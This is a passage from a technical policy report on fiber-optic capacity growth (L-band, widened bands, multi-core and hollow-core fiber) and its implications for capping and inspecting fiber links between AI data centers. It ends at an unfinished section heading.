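Erbium also works in the L band, so operators add that band first. C-band transceivers generally don't tune that far, so the operator has to buy L-band ones. The multiplexers at both ends and every amplifier in between must also accept the new wavelengths. In the older design, a coupler at each amplifier site separates the two bands, which pass through their own amplifiers and are then recombined. Newer units amplify both bands together.

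Ciena's newest equipment fills the C band with 24 wavelengths of 1.6 Tb/s each, for a total of 38.4 Tb/s. In *WaveLogic 6 Extreme*, Ciena advertises the same transceivers for the C and L bands together. Another 24 wavelengths in the L band bring the fiber to 76.8 Tb/s each way. Lightwave's *Cisco expands NCS 1000 family with open NCS 1004 transponder* gives the same total for Cisco's equipment. Adding the L band raises the traffic limit under a twelve-strand cap from 230.4 to 460.8 Tb/s each way.

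The work an upgrade takes depends on what the operator installed first. If the line already has amplifiers for both bands, technicians don't need to visit the amplifier huts. The operator adds L-band equipment only at sites where wavelengths join, leave or change route, and existing traffic keeps running, according to Ciena's *The benefits of an integrated CL band photonic line system*. If the line has C-band amplifiers and couplers, technicians must install L-band amplifiers at every hut, but C-band traffic can continue. Converge Digest's *Arelion doubles capacity per fiber pair on long-haul route with L-band* describes an L-band expansion on a busy North American route, using a line system whose maker says it can add the band without affecting service.

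Older lines are harder to upgrade. Nokia's *Level up your line systems without downtime* acknowledges that replacing an older C-band-only switching site interrupts traffic on the link being upgraded, though not on neighboring links. A coupler has to sit in the path of the light, so adding one means unplugging the fiber. The interruption would hardly deter a company capped at six fiber pairs, because it could upgrade one pair at a time and move that pair's traffic to the other five.

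Links short enough to need no amplifier huts are even easier to upgrade, because all the equipment is in the two data centers. Brodie Gage of Ciena writes that customers building regional links for AI training asked the company to avoid amplifier sites "at all costs". Ciena responded with a terminal for both the C and L bands that takes up six units of rack height, about 27 cm. An inspector who watched only the route would see no sign that such a link had been upgraded.

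### Why two bands carry less than twice as much

A photon passing through glass sometimes loses a little energy by setting a molecule vibrating, and continues at a longer wavelength. This process, called Raman scattering, is much more likely when light is already present at the longer wavelength. When both bands are full, the C-band signals therefore lose power to the L-band signals. The transfer is strongest between signals about 13 THz apart in frequency, so it is weak within the C band and much stronger across both bands.

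The C-band signals reach each amplifier weaker than they otherwise would, so they need more amplification and pick up more noise. The L-band signals arrive stronger and suffer more distortion from the Kerr effect. Operators can partly offset this imbalance by launching the shorter wavelengths with more power. In *Record 202.3 Tb/s Transmission over Field-Deployed Fibre* (2024), Yang, Sillekens and colleagues transmitted over the S, C and L bands and got the best result with a tilt of 5 decibels, a threefold difference in power across the spectrum.

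Raman transfer also complicates upgrades on a working line, because new light in the L band changes the power of every C-band signal. Ciena and Nokia both handle this by filling empty channels with artificial noise. Each new wavelength then replaces noise of about the same power, so the power of the other signals barely changes.

Ciena and Nokia disagree about whether adding the L band later doubles capacity. Ciena, which promotes installing amplifiers for both bands at the start, says the gain is smaller because the original amplifiers suit only the C band and the couplers use up some of the signal margin. Nokia, which sells later upgrades, says they do double capacity, with automatic tuning to remove the effect of Raman transfer. Neither company supports its claim with measurements, and each claim favors the company's own product.

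L-band amplifiers are also noisier, but this reduces capacity only slightly. The 1-decibel difference in the table means 26% more amplifier noise. In the GN model from the previous section, the best achievable SNR varies with the amplifier noise to the power of −2/3, so the SNR falls by 14%. If the C band has an SNR of 15 and a limit of 8 bit/s/Hz, the L band would have a limit of about 7.6, all else being equal. Its 4.8 THz would carry 36.4 Tb/s instead of 38.4, and the whole fiber would carry 74.8 Tb/s instead of 76.8. For a regulator estimating what a cap permits, it is therefore a good approximation that adding the L band doubles a fiber's capacity.

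### Six terahertz in each band

Chinese operators have widened the C and L bands to about 6 THz each. China Mobile and Huawei ran the first test of such a system in June 2022, according to Total Telecom's *Huawei helps China Mobile build world's largest 400G all-optical premium transmission*. China Mobile needed the extra spectrum to make up for capacity it gave up to reach longer distances. IEEE ComSoc's *China Mobile to deploy 400G QPSK by the end of 2023* reports that the company used QPSK in a 400 Gb/s trial over 5,616 km. QPSK tolerates more noise than 16QAM but carries half as many bits per symbol, so a 400 Gb/s wavelength needs more than 100 GHz, and fewer than 48 fit in an ordinary C band.

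Widening the bands requires new hardware along the whole line. Li Han of China Mobile called it disruptive to the entire system, including the core optical devices. By 2025 the equipment was working on a live network. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom and ZTE claim C+L band WDM first* describes a trial on China Telecom's backbone, using a system designed for 80 wavelengths of 800 Gb/s each across 12 THz. Its total capacity is 64 Tb/s, less than Ciena's 76.8 Tb/s, because the wavelengths carry only 5.3 bit/s/Hz. At 8 bit/s/Hz, the same 12 THz would carry 96 Tb/s.

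Engineers commonly quote about 100 Tb/s as the ceiling for the C and L bands on ordinary fiber. 周 (2026), in *我国团队创造世界最大单纤双向实时光传输容量纪录*, attributes this figure to Yang Chao, an engineer at the Chinese equipment maker CICT. The figure is rounded, and the actual limit depends on distance. Across 12 THz of spectrum, 100 Tb/s implies 8.3 bit/s/Hz, but Huawei's trial over 96.5 km exceeded 11 bit/s/Hz. At that efficiency, the widened bands could carry perhaps 130 Tb/s between two data centers that close together.

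### Experiments across the other bands

Since 2024, researchers have filled most of the low-loss range of standard fiber with signals. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) led the work behind the three highest results. NICT's *World Record 402 Tb/s Transmission in a Standard Commercially Available Optical Fiber* (2024) describes the first system to use all six bands. The system required six kinds of doped-fiber amplifier as well as Raman amplifiers, which use Raman scattering to transfer power to the signals from strong pump light at a shorter wavelength.

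NICT's *Novel Transmission Technique Enables World Record 430 Tb/s* (2025) reports a higher rate from less spectrum. The team used G.654 fiber, a low-loss type with a wider core that is increasingly popular between data centers. O-band wavelengths are short enough for light to travel through this core in three patterns, or modes, each of which can carry its own data. The receiver needs three parallel detectors to separate them. In the capacity identity, modes multiply traffic exactly as extra cores do, but a cap that counted cores would not count modes.

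NICT's *World Record* (2026) reports the latest result, which again used a single mode. It is more relevant to existing networks because the signal ran through installed fiber, with losses from splices, connectors and past repairs. The route went under London from UCL to a data center in the Docklands and back.

Much longer routes have carried less data. NTT's *Successful Demonstration of Long-Haul Optical Transmission at 160 Terabits per Second* (2025) describes an experiment by the Japanese telecom company in a laboratory loop with an amplifier every 80 km. To avoid needing new kinds of amplifier, NTT used a crystal at each amplifier site to shift signals from the unusual bands into the C and L bands. Ordinary erbium amplifiers boosted the signals, and a second conversion shifted them back. NTT also took advantage of Raman transfer, using power from the C and L bands to sustain signals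 near 1,700 nm, in a region beyond the U band that it calls the X band, where glass normally absorbs too much light. *On the Feasibility of SCL-Band Transmission over G.654.E-Compliant Long-Haul Fibre Links*, also from 2025, reports a simpler system with three bands and only doped-fiber amplifiers.

| Experiment | Distance | Bands | Spectrum | Rate | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
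| NICT, 2024 | 50 km | O to U | 37.6 THz | 402 Tb/s | 10.7 bit/s/Hz |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Metropolitan, installed | S, C, L | 15.6 THz | 202 Tb/s | 13.0 bit/s/Hz |
| NICT, 2025 | 10 km | O to L | 30.1 THz | 430 Tb/s | 14.3 bit/s/Hz (three modes in the O band) |
| NTT, 2025 | 1,040 km | S to X | 27 THz | 160 Tb/s | 5.9 bit/s/Hz |
| *On the Feasibility of SCL-Band Transmission*, 2025 | 1,552 km | S, C, L | 15.1 THz | Over 100 Tb/s | Over 6.6 bit/s/Hz |
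| NICT, 2026 | 39 km, installed | O to L | 42.4 THz | 450 Tb/s | 10.6 bit/s/Hz |

The 450 Tb/s is almost six times what Ciena's equipment could carry in both commercial bands. But the NICT figures, and that of Yang and colleagues, assume perfect error correction. With existing codes, NICT's 402 Tb/s fell to 378 and the 202 Tb/s fell to 189.5, a loss of about 6% each. NICT's teams also filled part of the spectrum with shaped noise instead of real signals, and decoded the signals later from recordings. The experiments show that the fiber can carry this much data, but they did not demonstrate equipment that could do so continuously.

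NTT's result is the better guide to capacity between sites as far apart as Microsoft's in Wisconsin and Atlanta. NTT used 27 THz of spectrum over 1,040 km and got about twice the 76.8 Tb/s of the commercial bands. Over 560 km, it got 189.5 Tb/s.

### Why throughput grows more slowly than spectrum

Saavedra, Semrau and Bayvel (2019), in *Capacity Increases Obtained Extending the Transmission Bandwidth in Optical Communication Systems*, modeled a 2,000 km link with an amplifier every 80 km. Widening the spectrum 3.7-fold, from 9 to 33 THz, raised throughput about 3.2-fold, to 242.2 Tb/s, so average spectral efficiency fell from 8.4 to 7.3 bit/s/Hz.

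Most of the new spectrum lies at shorter wavelengths, where the glass loses more light and the amplifiers add more noise in restoring it. Filling more spectrum also increases the distortion that signals cause in one another through the Kerr effect. This increase is modest because most of the distortion comes from nearby wavelengths, and the total grows roughly with the logarithm of the bandwidth. With noise and Kerr distortion included, the SNR in the model ranged from about 4 at the shortest wavelengths to 40 near 1,580 nm, which correspond to 4.6 and 10.7 bit/s/Hz by Shannon's formula. Raman transfer lowered the SNR by another 2.5 decibels on average, or 44%.

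Despite these large losses of signal quality, throughput ended only 13% below proportional growth, because capacity depends on the logarithm of the SNR. However, the model assumed nearly ideal amplifiers in every band. Sohanpal and colleagues instead used noise figures they had measured and a route of 1,040 km. Going from the C and L bands to all five bands in their study gave about four times the spectrum but 2.98 times the throughput, and each bit took 48% more energy to send.

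Both models let the operator launch as much light as the signals need, but installed networks often can't. Jarmolovičius and colleagues attribute this to eye safety rules, the power ratings of switches and couplers, poor splices, and the risk that a sharply bent fiber fails at high power. When total power is fixed, every added wavelength leaves less for the rest. The group modeled six 80 km stretches with all six bands in use and found a throughput of 453 Tb/s with no limit on power. A limit of 32 milliwatts cut that to 167 Tb/s. Under that limit, 24 THz of spectrum was enough to reach 90% of the lower figure, and the E and O bands added practically nothing.

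Sending some bands in the opposite direction is a partial remedy. Light is strongest where it enters the fiber, so this spreads the power between the two ends. In *GPU-Accelerated Optimisation of Symmetric Bidirectional Ultrawideband Coherent Transmission Under Launch Power Constraints*, Jarmolovičius, Sillekens and colleagues (2026) calculated that reversing the O band alone would raise capacity by up to 24.5% under a power limit of 63 milliwatts. With no power limit, reversing bands raised capacity by less than 1%.

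### What operators can buy in 2026

Equipment that uses the C and L bands together is now a standard product for links between AI sites. Nokia reports that the largest AI and cloud companies want to fill both bands on hundreds of fiber pairs. Ciena sells 800 Gb/s pluggable modules for either band. Gage says that customers often can't switch on a network until its full capacity is in place. Converge Digest's *Coherent advances multi-rail optical transport platform* describes an amplifier card from the component maker Coherent that serves four C+L lines in one rack unit.

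How a cap would erode depends partly on whether a line already uses the L band. A new AI link that starts with both bands full already has the doubling from the L band, and a cap based on its actual traffic would account for it. An older line that uses only the C band could still double its capacity by adding the L band. A regulator who estimated future traffic from a mixture of old and new lines would underestimate it for the old ones.

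None of the other four bands is in commercial long-distance use, although short links between data centers use the O band, typically without amplifiers. Converge Digest's *1Finity Launches Open 800G+ Optical Line System for AI-Scale Networks* describes a line system designed for AI networks, due on sale in fall 2026, that still covers only the C and L bands.

The S band is the closest to market. The Japanese manufacturer Furukawa Electric planned to ship samples of an S-band amplifier from the second half of 2025, according to Converge Digest. Its stated noise figure of 4.7 decibels is much better than the 7 decibels that Sohanpal and colleagues measured for a thulium amplifier. Donodin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025), in *Bismuth-doped fiber amplifier for full S-band amplification*, presented the first single-stage bismuth amplifier to cover the whole band. In October 2026, 周 reported a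 real-time test of S-band transceiver modules at 400 Gb/s per wavelength, a third of the rate of the same group's modules for the C and L bands. Sohanpal and colleagues also rank the S band next when they count the energy used by both transceivers and amplifiers, but the E band is slightly ahead when they count only amplifiers.

Adding the S band, as Yang and colleagues did, would widen the usable spectrum to 15.6 THz. At 8 bit/s/Hz, a fiber would then carry about 125 Tb/s, 1.6 times the 76.8 Tb/s of today's C and L bands. The operator would again need new amplifiers, couplers and transceivers. Companies have little reason to make this upgrade while they can light another fiber pair more cheaply with mass-produced equipment, but a fiber cap would remove that option.

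Conventional fiber has a limited amount of usable spectrum. NICT's record rose by only 12% between 2024 and 2026, and *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission* (2026) describes experiments using 37 to 42 THz of spectrum as nearly exhausting the fiber's low-loss range. A company that wanted several times more than 450 Tb/s from one strand would have to replace it with a different type of fiber.

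## Multi-core and hollow-core fiber

Two newer kinds of fiber can carry more data than a conventional strand. Multi-core fiber has several light paths in one strand of glass, and hollow-core fiber guides light through air or another gas. A company can't convert strands already in the ground, so these fibers erode a fiber cap only where it lays new cable or replaces old cable. But companies are laying a lot of new cable between AI data centers, and a cap would give them a reason to choose higher-capacity fiber.

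### Several cores in one strand

In a conventional strand, light travels along a core 8 or 9 micrometers (µm) wide at the center of a glass cylinder 125 µm wide. The surrounding glass, called the cladding, keeps the light in the core and makes the strand strong enough to handle. A multi-core strand has extra cores in the cladding, and each core can carry a full set of wavelengths.

Crosstalk, the leakage of light from one core into another, limits the number of cores. Light in a core spreads slightly into the surrounding glass, and some of it enters neighboring cores, where the receivers at the far end pick it up as noise. A filter can't remove this noise because it has the same wavelengths as the signal. Leakage falls steeply with distance, so placing cores a few micrometers farther apart greatly reduces it. Designers can also surround each core with a ring of glass that confines the light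 more tightly, or send signals in opposite directions through neighboring cores so that most of the leaked light travels away from the receiver it would disturb.

A fiber of standard width has room for only a few cores. *High-Dimensional Quantum Key Distribution via full Core-mode Encoding over Deployed Multicore Fibers* (2026) describes four-core fiber that runs across the campus of the Universidad de Concepción in Chile. Its cores sit at the corners of a square 50 µm on a side, about 35 µm from the center of the fiber and 27 µm from the edge of the glass. Moving the cores outward to fit more of them would let light escape into the plastic coating.

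The standard width matters because connectors, splicing machines and cables are made for it. A thicker strand has room for more cores, but it is stiffer and breaks more easily when bent. NICT (2022) sent more than 1 petabit per second (Pb/s, or 1,000 Tb/s) through a four-core fiber of standard width, an average of more than 250 Tb/s per core, and described such fiber as compatible with existing cabling. The test used 801 wavelengths across 20 THz of spectrum.

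At each end of the strand, a fan-out device connects every core to its own ordinary strand. Aligning the parts is harder than with conventional fiber because a multi-core plug must also be turned to exactly the right angle, while a plug with one central core works at any rotation. On one link in Concepción, the glass caused about 0.13 decibels of loss. The connectors, splices and fan-outs caused the other 10.6 decibels, as much as 53 km of cable would. The researchers attribute this partly to the frequent rearrangement of a test network, so a permanent link should lose less light.

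### Nineteen cores at the standard width

NICT and the manufacturer Sumitomo Electric fitted nineteen cores into a strand of standard width by allowing the crosstalk. They placed the cores so close together that the signals mix thoroughly on the way, and separated them afterward by calculation. Each core carries two polarizations, so the receiver has to recover 38 signals from 38 different mixtures of them:

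$$\mathbf{y} = H\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of signals sent, $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of signals received, and $H$ is a 38-by-38 table that gives the share of each sent signal in each received one. The processor estimates $H$ and reverses its effect, a method called MIMO (multiple input, multiple output) processing. The table has 1,444 entries, while nineteen separate fibers would need nineteen tables of four entries each, or 76 entries. By this rough count, the processor does nineteen times as much work to unmix the same data.

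NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025) reports 1.02 Pb/s over 1,808 km with this fiber. The signals went 21 times around an 86.1 km loop on 180 wavelengths in the C and L bands, and each core carried an average of 54 Tb/s. NICT did the MIMO processing afterward, on recorded signals. To use this fiber, an operator would need receivers that take in the signals from all nineteen cores at once, whereas fiber with well-separated cores works with transceivers already on sale.

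| Fiber | Distance | Total rate | Average per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 separate cores (NICT) | 12,345 km | 138 Tb/s | 35 Tb/s |
| 12 coupled cores, installed cable | 1,017 km | 389 Tb/s | 32 Tb/s |
| 19 coupled cores (NICT) | 63.5 km | 1,700 Tb/s | 89 Tb/s |
| 19 coupled cores, lower loss (NICT) | 1,808 km | 1,020 Tb/s | 54 Tb/s |
| 24 cores (China, October 2026) | 10.3 km | 3,200 Tb/s | 133 Tb/s |

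The twelve-core result comes from *389.3-Tb/s 1017-km C-band Transmission over Field-Installed 12-Coupled-Core Fiber Cable* (2025), which reports a test over cable installed outdoors. The fiber carried 32 Tb/s per core, close to what an ordinary fiber carries in the C band over a similar distance, so the twelve cores provided nearly twelve times the capacity.

The Chinese result in the last row is the highest in the table and in one respect the most practical, because the equipment decoded the data in real time. 周 reports that the team sent signals in both directions over the S, C and L bands, used commercial coherent modules, and arranged the cores to limit crosstalk. The total is 32 times the 100 Tb/s that the team considers the limit for a conventional fiber. The cores account for a factor of 24, and the S band accounts for most of the remaining increase. The same team had reached 2.5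 Pb/s in March, according to China National Radio.

Laboratories have reached much higher capacities by sending several modes, or patterns of light, through every core. *Record-Breaking 1935.6 bit/s/Hz Spectral Efficiency in 19-Ring-Core Fiber Transmission* (2025) reports an estimated 25.24 Pb/s for one strand. Spectral efficiency averages about 102 bit/s/Hz for each of the nineteen cores, roughly ten times that of NICT's best single-mode systems. The paper also lists earlier experiments, including 10.66 Pb/s through 38 cores with three modes each and 1.2 Pb/s through a four-core strand 160 µm wide. These fibers show how much one strand could carry in principle, but they are far from ready for use between data centers.

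### Who would buy multi-core cable

Companies have had little reason to buy multi-core fiber for use on land, where a cable with thousands of ordinary strands already fits in a duct and needs no fan-outs. They have more reason to use it undersea, where cables hold far fewer strands. In 2023, Google and the Japanese company NEC announced that they would use two-core fiber in a cable linking Taiwan, the Philippines and the United States.

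A cap on strands would make them scarce between data centers, as they already are in undersea cables. Multi-core cable needs fan-outs and extra amplifiers (one set per core at every hut), but under a cap this would be a minor burden compared with being refused more fiber.

### Counting cores

Each of the Concepción cables holds two strands with a total of eight cores, so an inspector who counted strands would report only a quarter of the light paths.

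If a treaty limits cores instead, the simplest check is to count strands on the equipment side of the fan-outs, where each core has its own ordinary strand. But manufacturers may eventually build the fan-out into the amplifier or the transceiver, which would leave no separate strands to count. The definition should therefore refer to the cores themselves. Technicians can count the cores in a strand with the small microscopes they already use to check connectors for dirt. They have to unplug the strand first, so inspectors would probably rely on the owner's declaration and check a sample.

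Counting cores misses modes, so a more durable unit is the light path. A light path is one signal-carrying route that can use every wavelength independently of the other routes. A conventional strand contains one path, a four-core strand contains four, and a four-core strand with three modes per core contains twelve. Drafters can adopt this definition now without drawback, because it gives the same number as counting strands for nearly all installed fiber.

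### Guiding light through a hollow core

A solid core holds light because its refractive index is slightly higher than the cladding's, so light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects completely. Air has a lower index than glass, so light traveling through the air inside a plain glass tube would soon leak out through the wall.

Hollow-core fiber of the current type has a ring of very thin glass tubes around the empty center. Light that strikes a tube wall reflects partly from the front surface and partly from the back. At most wavelengths the two reflections reinforce each other and send the light back to the center. At a few wavelengths the light resonates inside the wall and escapes:

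$$\lambda_m = \frac{2t}{m}\sqrt{n^2 - 1}, \qquad m = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

In this formula, $t$ is the wall thickness and $n$ is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.44. A wall 0.5 µm thick has its longest resonance at 1.04 µm, well away from the C band at 1.55 µm. Engineers call the design anti-resonant because it works between the resonances. Smaller tubes nested inside the first ones return most of the light that gets past the first wall.

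According to *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026), leakage falls with the fourth power of the core's radius, so widening the core by 10% cuts leakage by about a third. But a wider core also supports more modes and loses more light in bends, which limits how far manufacturers can widen it.

### Lower loss, less distortion and less delay

The best anti-resonant hollow-core fibers lost 0.65 decibels per kilometer (dB/km) in 2019, 0.174 in 2022 and 0.091 in 2025, according to Saber and Jiang's *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026). Researchers have since reported a loss of 0.052 dB/km over 40 km, and 0.040 in another hollow fiber. Based on models, the ultimate limit may be near 0.02. The record for solid glass is about 0.14 dB/km, only 30% better than four decades ago. Saber and Jiang, who work at Huawei's Canadian research center, warn that the hollow-core records come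 from individual fibers of modest length and that different methods of measuring such low losses can disagree by tens of percent.

Ordinary fiber loses 0.2 dB/km, so 1% of the light remains after 100 km. At a loss of 0.1 dB/km, 10% would remain, and at 0.05 dB/km, 32% would. Lower loss allows amplifiers to be much farther apart. Francesco Poletti, who co-invented the current design, says in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed research team builds hollow-core cable with lowest signal loss* that operators could "skip one in every two or three amplifier sites". Saber and Jiang describe a laboratory experiment over 6,660 km with amplifiers every 266 km. At that spacing, a straight route from Wisconsin to Atlanta would need four amplifier huts, compared with thirteen at 80 km, which would make a secret link easier to build because there would be fewer huts to hide.

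The second gain is lower distortion. The Kerr effect, which limits the useful power in ordinary fiber, arises when light passes through glass, but in hollow-core fiber more than 99% of the light travels in air. *Energy-Efficient Hollow-Core Fibre Transmission* (Sohanpal, Sillekens and colleagues, 2026) puts the nonlinearity three to four orders of magnitude lower than in ordinary fiber. In its model of a 200 km link, the launch power that gives the highest throughput rises from about 2 milliwatts per wavelength in ordinary fiber to 100 milliwatts in hollow-core fiber.

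Light also travels faster in air than in glass. According to Saber and Jiang, this cuts the one-way delay from about 4.9 to 3.3 microseconds per kilometer, or by roughly a third. Most other sources put the reduction at about 30%.

Hollow-core fiber has a wide low-loss range as well. In the 0.091 dB/km fiber, loss stayed below 0.1 dB/km across about 18 THz. Manufacturers can move this range elsewhere in the spectrum by changing the wall thickness. But operators can use only the parts for which they have amplifiers, so for now they are limited to much the same bands as in ordinary fiber.

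### What ten more decibels would add

Less loss and less distortion both raise the SNR of the link. By Shannon's formula for two polarizations, multiplying a high SNR by ten, which is a gain of 10 decibels, raises the highest possible spectral efficiency by

$$\Delta\eta \approx 2\log_2 10 \approx 6.6 \text{ bit/s/Hz}$$

On a link that starts with an SNR of 15 and a limit of 8 bit/s/Hz, the exact gain is slightly smaller, raising the limit to 14.5 bit/s/Hz. In 4.8 THz of the C band, that would raise a fiber's limit from 38.4 to 69.5 Tb/s, an increase of about 80% without new spectrum.

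Today's transceivers can't deliver most of that gain, because they add noise of their own. Sohanpal and colleagues add a term for it to the GN model:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{P}{A + kP^3 + \kappa P}$$

As before, $P$ is the launch power, $A$ is the amplifier noise and $kP^3$ is the Kerr distortion. The new term $\kappa P$ grows in proportion to the signal, so raising the launch power doesn't make the signal stronger relative to it. Even without amplifier noise and Kerr distortion, the SNR could not exceed $1/\kappa$.

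Transceiver noise contributes 0.01 to $\kappa$ in their model. The rest comes from intermodal interference in the hollow-core fiber, where some light enters slower modes and returns to the main one late, acting as noise. Over 1,000 km this adds about 0.006. The SNR therefore can't exceed about 61, which corresponds to 11.9 bit/s/Hz. In most of the cases they modeled, a 1,000 km hollow-core link had somewhat over a fifth more throughput than one of ordinary fiber. The extra power added almost nothing to throughput. On the 200 km link, reducing the power per wavelength from 100 to about 4 milliwatts lowered throughput by only 0.27%.

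The loss of most of the gain is easiest to follow on a shorter link. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *System-Level Limits of Higher-Order QAM in Hollow-Core Fiber Systems*, calculate the SNR over 100 km at 64 GBd:

| | Ordinary fiber | Hollow-core fiber | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR of the link alone | 27.0 dB | 34.9 dB | 7.9 dB |
| SNR after transceiver noise and other penalties | 22.5 dB | 24.1 dB | 1.6 dB |

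By Shannon's formula, the difference in the link alone corresponds to 5.2 bit/s/Hz, but only 1.1 remains once transceiver noise is included. Faster transceivers make the problem worse. In the same model, the best SNR that a high-performance transceiver can deliver over a perfect link falls from 28.8 decibels at 32 GBd to 21.2 at 128 GBd, and an ordinary commercial transceiver delivers 2 to 3 decibels less. These figures are calculated from published trends in components, not measured on a particular product, but Sohanpal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model.

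A hollow-core link would therefore gain perhaps 20% in capacity when the company lays the cable, and the rest later, as it installs transceivers with less noise. These transceivers would add little capacity on a long route of ordinary glass, where the fiber's own noise sets the limit, so a regulator who estimated future growth from ordinary routes would underestimate it for hollow-core ones.

### The trials of 2026

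*China's hollow-core fiber trial pushes 51.3 Tb/s over 128 miles* (Uko, June 2026) describes a trial that covered 128 miles (206 km) without regenerating the signal, as does *China just sent 51.3 Tb/s through hollow fiber without boosters* (Udinmwen, 2026). Over that distance, ordinary fiber with a loss of 0.2 dB/km would let through about one part in 13,000 of the light, while fiber with a loss of 0.1 dB/km would let through nearly 1%. Two data centers 200 km apart could therefore have a 51.3 Tb/s link with no equipment along the route.

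A much longer trial followed in November. China Telecom, the fiber maker YOFC and the equipment maker ZTE sent 64 Tb/s in each direction at once over 1,007 km, according to Xinhua's *China completes 1,000-km hollow-core fiber transmission verification* (2026). According to 周's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, the team replaced the air in the fiber with pure argon and kept the loss of the whole line below 0.1 dB/km. Air contains carbon dioxide, which absorbs light in narrow frequency ranges. In Saber and Jiang's model, carbon dioxide noticeably weakens about half the channels in the L band but hardly affects the C band. With an air-filled fiber, an operator could therefore gain less capacity than usual by adding the L band.

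The 64 Tb/s equals the design capacity of the C- and L-band system that China Telecom and ZTE had earlier tried on their conventional network. Xinhua reports that the hollow-core trial also used existing transmission equipment. So the new fiber apparently did not raise the rate in either direction, which would make sense if transceivers set the limit. The technicians nevertheless told Xinhua that the fiber doubles capacity and extends reach by 60% compared with the best solid fiber. The doubling most likely comes from sending signals in both directions through one strand.

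Some laboratory results are far higher. Saber and Jiang mention about 550 Tb/s over the S, C and L bands of a single hollow-core fiber. Sohanpal and colleagues cite an experiment that sent 423.7 Tb/s in one direction and 426.5 Tb/s in the other. The total, 850 Tb/s, is nearly twice NICT's best single-mode result in conventional fiber.

Companies have also begun to use hollow-core fiber commercially. Microsoft, which bought the British manufacturer Lumenisity in 2022, had about 1,200 km of it carrying live traffic by the time of the Tom's Hardware report. Xinhua mentions a commercial line between Shenzhen and Hong Kong and more than ten other commercial and pilot projects in Asia, Europe and elsewhere.

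### One strand for both directions

Ordinary glass fiber scatters a little light back toward the sender. If both directions used the same wavelengths on one strand, this light would interfere with the incoming signal, so operators normally use a separate strand for each direction. Hollow-core fiber scatters back about 10,000 times less light, by Saber and Jiang's figures, so both directions can use every wavelength on one strand.

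If a single strand works as a complete link, an operator could say that it has no pairs, and a rule that counts pairs would have nothing to count. A rule that counts strands still gives a definite number, but that number no longer limits traffic as the drafters expected. Twelve hollow strands can work as twelve two-way links, whereas twelve ordinary strands form only six pairs.

The table shows how much traffic a twelve-strand cap would allow if every path carried 76.8 Tb/s, as with Ciena's C- and L-band equipment.

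| Type of strand | Paths in each direction | Traffic each way |
|---|---|---|
| One solid core | 6 | 460.8 Tb/s |
| Hollow core, used both ways | 12 | 921.6 Tb/s |
| Four solid cores | 24 | 1,843.2 Tb/s |

A better definition would count each direction of each path separately. A conventional pair would count as two, as would a hollow strand carrying traffic both ways, and a four-core strand would count as four if each core carries traffic one way. Under a limit of twelve such units, all three kinds of cable would carry 460.8 Tb/s each way. Extra cores and two-way use would no longer raise the capacity allowed under the limit, but the gain in signal quality, about a fifth with present transceivers, would remain.

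Inspectors would have to look at the equipment to apply this rule. Hollow-core cables usually end in short lengths of ordinary fiber, which connect to the amplifiers and transceivers, so a hollow strand looks like any other at the building's panel. A device that separates incoming from outgoing light would reveal two-way use. A timing test would reveal the type of fiber, because a signal takes about 4.9 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through glass and about 3.3 milliseconds through air.

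Two-way use may be harder outside the laboratory. Where solid fiber meets hollow fiber, about 3.5% of the light reflects unless the manufacturer treats the junction, and these reflections can bounce back and forth along the link. Saber and Jiang consider this a possible practical limit that researchers haven't studied enough. The November trial is some evidence against this, since the team reportedly imitated the conditions of a working network and left a margin for maintenance.

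### Sites farther apart

A fiber count doesn't measure delay, which hollow-core fiber reduces. *Real Time Fully Loaded C band Low Latency Long Haul Transmission* (2025), from Microsoft, reports a saving of more than 1.5 milliseconds per 1,000 km. In the November trial, a signal crossed the full route in 3.43 milliseconds, where ordinary fiber would have taken about 4.9.

A company can use the shorter delay to speed up an existing link or to put its sites farther apart. At 3.3 microseconds per kilometer instead of 4.9, light travels almost 50% farther in the same time. If the delay between Wisconsin and Atlanta, 1,100 km apart, is acceptable, hollow-core fiber would allow about 1,630 km. The area within reach of a given site grows by a factor of 2.2. A larger area has more places with spare power, which matters to companies that split a cluster mainly because electricity is scarce.

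The delay matters more when the sites must wait for each other more often. Over 1,100 km, hollow-core fiber saves about 3.5 milliseconds per round trip. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites wait for one round trip per step, the saving is a negligible 0.04% of the time. If each step requires a thousand consecutive round trips, the saving is 3.5 seconds. Data parallelism is much closer to the first case. The second case describes methods that divide the model itself between sites, which today's developers mostly avoid over long distances. Lower delay could make such methods more attractive, and a cap on fibers would not slow that change.

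### Cost, splicing and standards

Saber and Jiang note that manufacturers have published little about the price of hollow-core cable. They expect adoption to depend more on the cost of joints and the share of usable fiber from each production run than on loss. The tubes inside the fiber must keep the same dimensions over its whole length, and one manufacturing team has held them to within about 1% over 20 km. *Science and Technology Daily* reports that low-loss hollow-core fiber was previously expensive and available only in limited lengths, and that the November trial depended on a better way of drawing long pieces.

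Hollow-core fiber has become much easier to join. Automated machines now splice two hollow fibers in under 100 seconds, with an average loss of 0.05 dB. With a splice every 5 km, this adds only 0.01 dB/km. Joints between hollow and solid fiber lose up to 0.2 dB, but a link needs them only at its ends and at amplifiers.

Maintenance is less settled. Operators normally find a break by sending a pulse of light into the fiber and timing the faint light that scatters back. Hollow-core fiber's weak scattering permits two-way use but makes this test much harder, both for operators and for an inspector trying to trace a strand from one end. Nobody yet knows how the thin glass walls will age, or how far moisture will travel into a broken cable before a crew repairs it. Intermodal interference in real cables is also uncertain, because bends and stress can increase it.

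Standards for hollow-core fiber are still being prepared. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* describes work in an International Telecommunication Union study group and work on test methods in China, with specifications from the International Electrotechnical Commission expected later. It also lists six manufacturers or partnerships that are expanding production, including Corning, YOFC, and Microsoft with Lumenisity. A buyer as large as Microsoft can go ahead without a standard, but smaller companies usually want a second supplier whose cable is compatible with the first's.

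### When the new cable might arrive

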